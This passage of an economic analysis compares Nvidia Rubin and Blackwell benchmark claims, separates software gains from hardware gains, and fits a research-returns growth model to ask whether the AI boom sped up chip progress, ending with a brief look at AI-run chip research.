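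But the advantage varies greatly with the workload. On DeepSeek V4 Pro with few users, the H200 was competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* uses InferenceX data to report that the GB300 delivers up to 10 times Hopper's performance per watt on Kimi K2.6 and up to 20 times on GLM5.1. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a similar lead on another agent benchmark, AA-AgentPerf.

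Training results cover fewer chips. According to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, GB300s trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200s in the June 2026 round. That is close to the GB300's 1.5-fold advantage in peak 4-bit speed, and works out to about 1.4 times the performance per watt and per dollar. Peak speed is a better guide to training than to inference because training processes many tokens at once and so depends more on arithmetic. Nvidia entered only Blackwell systems in that round, so the results don't include Rubin.

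### Nvidia's claims for Vera Rubin

Nvidia and its customers have published several comparisons of Vera Rubin racks with Blackwell racks:

| Gain | Workload | Baseline | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the tokens per megawatt | DeepSeek R1, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | GB200 with 2025 software | CoreWeave, a cloud company |
| Over 10 times per kilowatt | Kimi K3, coding and business agents | GB300 | Nvidia; MLCommons had yet to verify the Rubin result |
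| Up to 30 times per megawatt | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX coding sessions | GB300 | Nvidia; SemiAnalysis had yet to review it |
| Up to 3.7 times per rack | MLPerf Inference v6.1 | GB300 | Nvidia, under MLPerf rules |

CoreWeave's tenfold gain applies at about 150 tokens per second per user. Ibarra and colleagues compared the same Rubin results with their own GB300 measurements from July 2026 and found that Rubin generated about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as many at 200. The ratio reached 5.4 at 300 tokens per second, but only because the GB300 could barely run at that speed.

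Rubin's lead per dollar was a little smaller. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that each Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. A dollar spent on Rubin bought about 1.5 times as many tokens as one spent on an up-to-date GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and three times as many at 200.

The Kimi K3 comparison required at least 50 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia's 32 Rubin chips generated 41,414 tokens per second in total, and 48 GB300s generated 2,210. Rubin therefore generated 28 times as many tokens per chip and 11 times as many per kilowatt. The power figures are odd, because they come to 1,250 watts per GB300, which is below the chip's rating, and 3,150 watts per Rubin, which is well above its rating. If power were counted in the same proportion to each chip's rating, the ratio per kilowatt would rise to about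 17.

A minimum speed can turn a moderate hardware gain into a very large gain in the number of users a chip can serve. At 50 tokens per second, each step can take at most 20 milliseconds. Suppose an older chip needs 15 milliseconds to read the weights, which leaves 5 for users' caches. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra, according to Ibarra and colleagues. A chip with that advantage over the older one reads the weights in 5.4 milliseconds and can read 8.2 times as much cache in the remaining 14.6, so it can serve 8.2 times as many users. If the older chip needed 19 milliseconds for the weights, the ratio would be 37. If the weights took 15 milliseconds but each step could take 100, the ratio would be only 3.1.

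The GB300s in the Kimi K3 test were probably near such a limit, since they handled only one request per chip, while the Rubin chips handled 32 each. Customers who need that speed benefit, but those running slow overnight jobs would gain much less.

The 30-fold figure has the same weakness. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, also reports up to 35 times lower cost per token, and up to 15 times more throughput per megawatt for the GB300 than for Hopper. Each figure is a maximum, and the maximums may occur at different speeds, so it would be a mistake to multiply the 30-fold and 15-fold power figures to get a 450-fold gain from Hopper to Rubin.

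The 3.7-fold gain in MLPerf is a better measure of the hardware improvement, because Nvidia submitted both systems in the same round. Rubin has 3.5 times the GB300's 8-bit speed and 2.3 times its 4-bit speed, so the result is close to what one would expect from the specifications. The gain is about 2.3 times per watt at Rubin's 2,300-watt rating, and 1.9 times per dollar at Morgan Stanley's rack prices.

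### How much was software

Software can improve faster than hardware. According to Nvidia, software alone raised the GB300's throughput by up to 2.7 times between two MLPerf rounds about seven months apart, and the next round brought a further gain of up to 1.6 times. *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that software gave the GB200 a fourfold gain in performance per watt. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a program that made one B200 server respond about three times as fast, mainly by removing delays between steps.

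The cost estimates by Ibarra and colleagues cover the same GB200 with software from 2025 and from 2026, so they can be used to estimate roughly how much of CoreWeave's result came from software. At 150 tokens per second, a dollar spent on Rubin bought nearly eight times as many tokens as one spent on the GB200 with the 2025 software, and 1.5 to 3 times as many as one spent on the GB200 with the 2026 software. Software improvements on the GB200 therefore account for between half and four-fifths of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 200 tokens per second, they reduced Rubin's advantage from five times to three, which is about a third of the gain on the same scale.

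Comparing Rubin and the GB200 at their launches favors Rubin, because its software starts out more mature. Engineers had to rewrite Hopper's most important code for Blackwell, whereas Rubin can run Blackwell's code from the start. CoreWeave can fairly reply that Rubin's software is also new and will improve, as the GB200's did.

Old chips can also look worse because nobody tunes software for them. Quilici and colleagues say this is true of Hopper chips running Kimi K3. The boom may well have led to better software, given how many of Nvidia's engineers work on it, but that is different from progress in the chips themselves.

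### Looking for an earlier series

Calling any of this an acceleration would require similar measurements from before 2022. MLPerf existed then, but it keeps replacing its tests, and all the language models in its June 2026 training round came out after ChatGPT. Quilici and colleagues do not list the A100 among the chips for AgentX.

Nvidia advertises a 30-fold gain for Rubin over the GB300, the same gain it advertised in 2022 for the H100 over the A100. The conditions differ too much for a close comparison, but Nvidia was clearly advertising very large gains before the boom.

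Memory bandwidth is more useful, because it matters for text generation and has appeared on specification sheets for many years. Epoch AI found in 2023 that bandwidth across AI accelerators had grown 18% a year, doubling only every 4.1 years. The table gives the bandwidth of each of Nvidia's main chips and the yearly growth since the previous chip.

| Chip | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Growth in bandwidth | Growth per watt |
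|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.9 | — | — |
| A100 | 1.56 | +20% | +9% |
| H100 | 3.35 | +52% | +12% |
| B200 | 8 | +54% | +29% |
| Rubin | 22 | +74% | +10% |

Memory bandwidth grew 31% a year from the V100 to the H100 and 63% a year from the H100 to Rubin. Growth in bandwidth per watt rose from 10% to 20% a year over the same periods, or to 28% if Rubin is rated at 1,800 watts. These increases are better evidence of acceleration than the peak FLOP/s figures. Their timing fits the boom only partly. Bandwidth was already growing 52% a year with the H100, and the largest gain per watt came with Blackwell, whose architecture predates the boom.

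Part of the gain also came from buying more memory. At the production costs estimated earlier, each dollar of high-bandwidth memory provides about 2.8 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in both the H100 and the B200. In Rubin it provides about 4.5, a rise of 30% a year, because Rubin uses HBM4, whose design was still partly undecided when the boom began. But at the $53 per gigabyte that Bernstein expects in 2027, Rubin's memory would cost about $15,300, and each dollar would buy only about half as much bandwidth as it did with the B200.

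## What the boom reveals about returns to research

By most of the measures above, chips improved at about the same rate after 2022 as before, while research spending by the main accelerator companies grew steeply. Extra research may do little to speed up improvement, or its effect may still be too small or too delayed to detect. A growth model can help separate these possibilities because it predicts how much faster chips should improve for a given increase in research.

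### A model of hardware progress

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, describes hardware progress with an equation adapted from a 1995 paper by the economist Chad Jones:

*g* = *δ* · *I*^*λ* · *H*^(−*φ*)

Here *H* is hardware efficiency, the computation that a dollar of hardware provides in a year, and *g* is its growth rate. *I* is research input, in inflation-adjusted dollars a year. The constant *δ* scales the equation to match the rate of progress in a known year.

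The exponent *λ* measures how strongly the rate of progress responds to research in the short run. If *λ* is 1, doubling research immediately doubles the rate of progress. *λ* is probably lower, because research teams duplicate one another's work and compete for the same engineers. If *λ* is 0.4, doubling research raises the rate of progress by 32%.

The exponent *φ* describes how much harder progress becomes as chips improve. It is positive if engineers find the easiest improvements first. GATE sets it at 0.0769, so each doubling of hardware efficiency lowers the rate of progress by about 5% unless research increases.

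These two effects determine how *g* changes over time. If research input grows at a rate *n*, then *g* itself grows at a rate of *λn* − *φg*. Progress is steady when the two terms are equal, which gives

*g* = (*λ*/*φ*) · *n*

The ratio *λ*/*φ* is the returns parameter, *r*. If *r* is 5 and research grows 5% a year, hardware efficiency grows 25% a year. Cumulative research also grows 5% a year in that case, so hardware efficiency doubles five times for each doubling of cumulative research.

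Growth rates in this model are continuous, which makes them slightly lower than the yearly percentages used so far. For example, GATE's starting rate of 27.5% compounds to 32% over a year.

### Estimates of r from earlier decades

The best-known evidence on *r* for chips concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that maintaining this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average pay of highly educated workers, according to an earlier version of the paper.

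Transistor counts grew at a continuous rate of 35% a year throughout, so dividing 35% by the growth of research gives a rough value for *r*. The result depends heavily on which research counts:

| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18 times | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Only the share that matches each firm's chip patents | 8 times | 4.8% | 7.3 |
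| Broader measure, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26 times | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347 times | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Intel's figures give the lowest value because the company accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. A company whose share of an industry's research is growing will appear to get poor returns, because much of the progress it builds on came from others. Measuring the boom by Nvidia's budget alone would create the same problem.

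Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimated *r* for computation per dollar instead of transistor counts. The estimate of 5.2 uses Epoch AI's GPU data, labeled 2006 to 2022, in which hardware efficiency grew 28% a year while cumulative research grew 5.4%. For computing hardware in general, the report's estimate is 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. The range of 4.3 to 7.1 shows how *r* differed between periods and is not a margin of error around 5.2. The true uncertainty is probably larger.

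Davidson's 5.2 nearly matches the 5.1 for Moore's law, but the two estimates are not independent, because Davidson took most of the research data from Bloom and colleagues. The GPU data come from Epoch AI's 2022 study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, and using that study's faster rate for machine-learning GPUs would raise *r* to 6.2.

The evidence for *λ* is much weaker. GATE's value of 0.4 comes from Stockfish, a chess program, because the best data available was for Stockfish. Chess programmers can test a new idea in hours, while chip engineers may wait months for a test wafer, so there is little reason to expect the same value for chips. Bloom and colleagues assume a *λ* of 1. They add that the value may be lower in the short run than in the long run, because duplicated work and talent shortages matter more when research doubles in a year than when it grows gradually.

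### What the model predicts for the boom

With a *λ* of 0.4 and a *φ* of 0.0769, *r* is 5.2. Keeping progress at 27.5% a year then requires research to grow by about 5% a year (27.5 / 5.2).

Suppose research growth jumps to 20% a year. This is close to what happened at the four companies counted earlier, whose research grew 17% to 22% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025. The rate of progress then follows

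*g*(*t*) = *rn* / (1 + (*rn*/*g*₀ − 1) · *e*^(−*λnt*))

where *g*₀ is the starting rate. After three years, *g* reaches only about 33%. In the yearly percentages used elsewhere, progress rises from 32% to 39%. The faster rate builds up gradually, so hardware after three years is just 8% better than it would have been on the old trend.

GATE's own simulations use a lower *λ* of 0.14, because the value of 0.4 applies to human research labor and GATE assumes that 1% more research spending buys only about 0.35% more labor. However, GATE keeps the *φ* that it calculated from a *λ* of 0.4. This lowers *r* to 1.8, so research has to grow 15% a year to keep progress steady. Davidson measured *r* in dollars, so it would be more consistent to leave *r* at 5.2 and lower *φ* to about 0.027.

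The next table compares these versions and adds one with *λ* = 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume. In each case progress starts at 27.5% and research grows 20% a year.

| *λ* | *φ* | *r* | Research growth needed for steady progress | Progress after 3 years | After 10 years | Eventual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 15% | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| 0.14 | 0.027 | 5.2 | 5% | 29% | 34% | 104% |
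| 0.4 | 0.077 | 5.2 | 5% | 33% | 46% | 104% |
| 1 | 0.192 | 5.2 | 5% | 41% | 76% | 104% |

(The eventual rates are theoretical. At 20% a year, research would grow 55-fold in twenty years, from GATE's starting estimate of $100 billion to over $5 trillion.)

Davidson's own model has a similar delay. If research growth rises from about 5% to 17% a year, hardware progress eventually reaches 88%, but only after more than ten years, because cumulative research takes that long to grow at the new rate.

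The prediction also depends on how much of the recent research growth exceeded the previous trend. The low estimate given earlier puts research about on that trend in 2025 and 6% above it in 2026, while the high estimate puts it 39% and 73% above. The table below multiplies the old rate of progress, 32% a year, by the ratio of research to its previous trend, raised to the power *λ*. It ignores development time.

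| *λ* | Low estimate, 2026 | High estimate, 2025 | High estimate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 37% | 41% |
| 1 | 34% | 47% | 61% |

If the low estimate is right, the boom has hardly tested the model. These companies' research was already growing about 18% a year after inflation, so the model predicts almost no change in progress whatever the value of *λ*. The two estimates also imply very different values of *r*. The value was about 1.7 if research growth of 18% a year supported progress of 27.5%, and about 7.4 if growth of 3.8% supported the same progress.

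### Why a short boom mainly tests λ

With *λ* at 0.14, raising *r* from 1.8 to 5.2 changes the predicted rate after three years by only one percentage point, whereas raising *λ* from 0.14 to 1 with *r* at 5.2 changes it by twelve percentage points. A few years of data can therefore help estimate *λ* but are of almost no use for estimating *r*.

A permanent 50% increase in research shows why *r* takes so long to measure. With a *λ* of 0.4, the rate of progress rises at once from 27.5% to 32%. It then drifts back toward 27.5% because better hardware is harder to improve, but about half of the increase remains after thirty years. Hardware eventually becomes about eight times as good as it would have been without the extra research. The size of that gain depends on *r*, but nobody could measure the gain in the first few years.

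Long series have the opposite weakness. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that when research and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data can identify the ratio *λ*/*φ* but neither exponent on its own. A fast response to research with quickly rising difficulty produces the same growth rates as a slow response with slowly rising difficulty. In the paper's example, US research and productivity from 1948 to 2014 were so closely correlated that 66 yearly observations provided only about as much information as three for separating the exponents. The best estimate of *λ* was 1.33, but the analysis could not rule out zero.

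A sudden boom could solve this problem, because research departs from its old path before hardware efficiency has had time to change much. That makes the years after 2022 more informative about *λ* than a much longer period of steady growth. But so far the departure has been too small compared with the errors in measuring progress.

By the rough estimate given earlier, a statistical test would detect a change only if growth in performance per dollar had risen from 38% to about 90% a year. That would require a *λ* of about 1.3 if research was 73% above trend, or about 2.1 if it was 39% above trend. The launch data therefore cannot exclude any *λ* between 0 and 1, the range that most researchers consider plausible.

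Purchase data don't give a precise estimate of *λ* either. The 90% interval for growth in the performance that an average dollar bought is 36% to 66% a year. If the rate were 36% without the boom and 66% with it, a 39% increase in research would imply a *λ* of 1.5. If both rates were 36%, *λ* would be zero. Most of the chips in those data were also designed before the boom, so even a precise growth rate would be little evidence about the research that the boom paid for.

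For Rubin, the sign of the implied *λ* depends on which power rating is used. From the B200 to Rubin, 8-bit performance per watt grew 33% a year if Rubin is rated at 2,300 watts, or 52% if it is rated at 1,800, compared with 38% from the A100 to the H100. If 39% more research explains the whole difference in growth rates between the two periods, *λ* is about −0.4 at 2,300 watts and 0.8 at 1,800.

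Data from future chips will help, but slowly. If *λ* is 0.4 and research stays 73% above trend, growth in performance per dollar would rise from 38% to 49% a year. If yearly flagship chips remain as scattered around the trend as they have been, the same statistical test would need about fourteen of them after the change to detect that rise, and it had three. Counting from Rubin, the fourteenth would arrive in about 2039.

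### Other explanations for a change in the rate

Even a clear acceleration would reveal *λ* only if extra research caused it. One-time gains from new number formats are the easiest alternative explanation to check. Measured at each chip's fastest format, performance per watt grew 78% a year from the H100 to the B200, up from 38% a year before that. Attributing the difference to 39% more research gives a *λ* of 1.8. At a fixed format, growth was 26% a year, which gives a *λ* of −1.0. Neither is a meaningful estimate, because Nvidia settled Blackwell's architecture before the boom, but they show how easily a format change could be mistaken for a very strong response to research.

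Ignoring the delay between research and its effect on chips causes a different error. Matching the chips of 2026 with the research budgets of 2026 assumes that research has an immediate effect. If the delay is three years, those chips reflect budgets from about 2023, before industry research had risen above its earlier forecast in real terms. Even the 9% excess of 2024 would raise the rate of progress only from 27.5% to 28.5% if *λ* were 0.4, and no existing data could detect that difference. An analyst who ignored the delay would see a large increase in research with little result and conclude that *λ* was close to zero.

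Rising difficulty can also hide a real effect of the boom. Davidson expected hardware progress to keep slowing in the 2020s because growth in cumulative research was falling from about 5% a year toward 4%. At an *r* of 5.2, this would eventually lower progress from 26% to 21% a year. If progress would have slowed without the boom, a steady rate since 2022 is evidence that the extra research helped. GATE adds a physical ceiling that slows progress further as chips approach it. Its default ceiling of 100,000 times the starting efficiency lowers the predicted rate after three years of fast research growth from 33% to about 30%.

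Competition affects price-performance more directly than it affects engineering. If *H* is measured by price-performance, the B200's gain per dollar would count as a result of research, even though it came from Nvidia's lower markup. Competition may also improve chips without an increase in total research, for example if it pushes companies to drop weak projects sooner. This would increase *δ* in the model, but there are too few observations to distinguish it from a higher *λ*.

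New formats and lower markups make chip improvement look more responsive to research than it is, while delays and rising difficulty make it look less responsive. The roughly steady rate of improvement since 2022 is therefore consistent with research having a moderate effect or none.

### The speed-up of the late 1990s

Chip progress has sped up before. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2018) reports that new process nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years after that. Each node roughly halved the silicon area that a transistor needed, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly. If each node halved the cost of a transistor, the move from three years to two increased the annual fall in cost from 21% to almost 30%.

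The continuous rate of progress rose by half. If research alone had caused this, then under the model it would have taken 2.8 times as much research with a *λ* of 0.4, and 18 times as much with a *λ* of 0.14. An 18-fold increase is roughly what Bloom and colleagues found over 43 years.

Flamm instead credits better coordination. In the early 1990s the US research consortium SEMATECH sponsored a shared roadmap, which later became international. It set out when makers of lithography machines, materials and other equipment had to have each new technology ready. A new node needs all of these at once, so one late supplier can hold up the rest. Coordination can therefore speed up progress even if total research stays the same, which in the model again means a higher *δ*.

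Part of the speed-up also came from Intel catching up. Intel had fallen behind after leaving the memory business in 1985, and in 1991 it adopted a new node three years after the memory makers. It caught up in 1997 by moving to a new node every two years while the rest of the industry still took three. AI accelerators could make a similar one-time gain now by moving to new nodes sooner.

More frequent nodes did not always mean proportionally faster progress. According to Intel figures cited by Flamm, the area per transistor shrank by 38% at each node from 130 to 22 nanometers, instead of 50%. With a new node every two years, the area fell by 21% a year, about the same rate as halving every three years. Bloom and colleagues measured the number of transistors on a chip and treated its growth since 1971 as steady. Whether progress sped up in the late 1990s therefore depends partly on the measure,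 as it does for the years since 2022.

The episode also suggests how long it takes to recognize a change. Industry roadmaps first put the shift to two-year nodes in 1995, but editions after 2004 put it in 1998. Flamm finds the case for the earlier date persuasive. Long after the shift, experts with data on the whole industry still disagreed by three years about when it had happened. The two-year cycle lasted until 2014, and by 2018 Intel was taking almost four years between nodes.

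Chip progress sped up substantially in the late 1990s and stayed faster for years, but this is poor evidence that money alone can speed it up. A closer parallel today would be Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers planning their products together more closely. Closer planning would explain the shorter gap between the last two HBM standards at least as well as higher research spending would.

### If chip spending stopped growing

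Forecasters disagree about whether price-performance would keep improving if spending on AI chips leveled off. Pessimists cite evidence that steady progress under Moore's law required exponentially growing research. Chip sales pay for that research, and AI accounts for a rising share of those sales. They argue that if sales stop growing, research will stop growing too. In the strongest version of this argument, efficiency gains would then fall to near zero.

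The other side points out that price-performance has kept improving for decades even as the sources of improvement changed. When transistors stopped getting faster as they shrank, designers turned to parallel processing, then tensor cores and shorter number formats. Few people predicted these replacements far in advance, so the lack of an obvious next one is weak evidence that progress will stop. Sales of phones and other products would also continue to fund some process research. Because chips take years to develop, much of the boom's research would reach customers only after spending had leveled off.

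The model supports the pessimists on the direction of the change but not on its size. If research stays constant, the rate of progress follows

*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ / (1 + *φg*₀*t*)

If research stays flat, progress falls from 27.5% a year to 23% after ten years and 19% after twenty, with a *φ* of 0.0769. With a *φ* of 0.192, the value that goes with a *λ* of 1, it falls to 18% and then 13%. Gains would come close to zero within a decade only if research collapsed, difficulty rose much faster than in the past, or chips reached a physical limit. A fall in research would slow progress more than a plateau would. Halving research, with a *λ* of 0.4, would immediately lower progress from 27.5% to 21%.

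Research spending might also keep growing for some time after sales stop growing. If Nvidia's revenue stayed flat and the share it spends on research rose from 7.5% back to its earlier 14.2%, research spending would almost double. Nvidia might not do this, since companies whose sales have stopped growing often cut costs instead.

Lower profit margins could raise price-performance during a plateau without any research. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 50% and its production costs stayed the same, its prices would halve. But Pilz and colleagues estimate that chips account for only about 58% of the cost of a large AI system, so a buyer would get about 41% more computation per dollar of total cost. Spread over ten years, this one-time gain would add between three and four percentage points a year to price-performance growth.

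Slower improvement therefore seems more likely than a stop or an unchanged trend. This depends mainly on *φ*, and we have learned little about it from the boom. A long plateau would be a better test, because we could then see directly from the rate of progress how fast chips become harder to improve.

### Chip research by AI systems

Forecasts in which AI systems take over chip research depend heavily on *r*. Better chips would let a fixed budget run more AI researchers, who could then design still better chips. If research input grows in proportion to *H*, the model becomes *g* = *δH*^(*λ*−*φ*), and progress speeds up by itself when *λ* exceeds *φ*, that is, when *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, each round of improvement would be slower than the last. Forethought notes that past data put *r* at about 5 for all research inputs together, and gives a 65% chance that AI-run chip research could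 sustain an acceleration, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

Human research budgets are an imperfect guide to this because they pay for test wafers, laboratory equipment and factory time as well as thinking. Cheaper AI researchers wouldn't make those other inputs more plentiful. If only the part of *λ* that comes from thinking counts, that part would have to be more than 19% of *λ* for progress to speed up by itself with an *r* of 5.2, and more than 55% with an *r* of 1.8. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when AI systems improve AI software, a shortage of another necessary input, such as computing power for experiments, can weaken the feedback. A shortage of test wafers could do the same in chip research. Human budgets may also understate what AI systems could do, because companies could copy a trained system as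 soon as they had the chips to run it, instead of competing for scarce engineers. AI-run research might therefore respond to extra spending faster than human research has during the boom.
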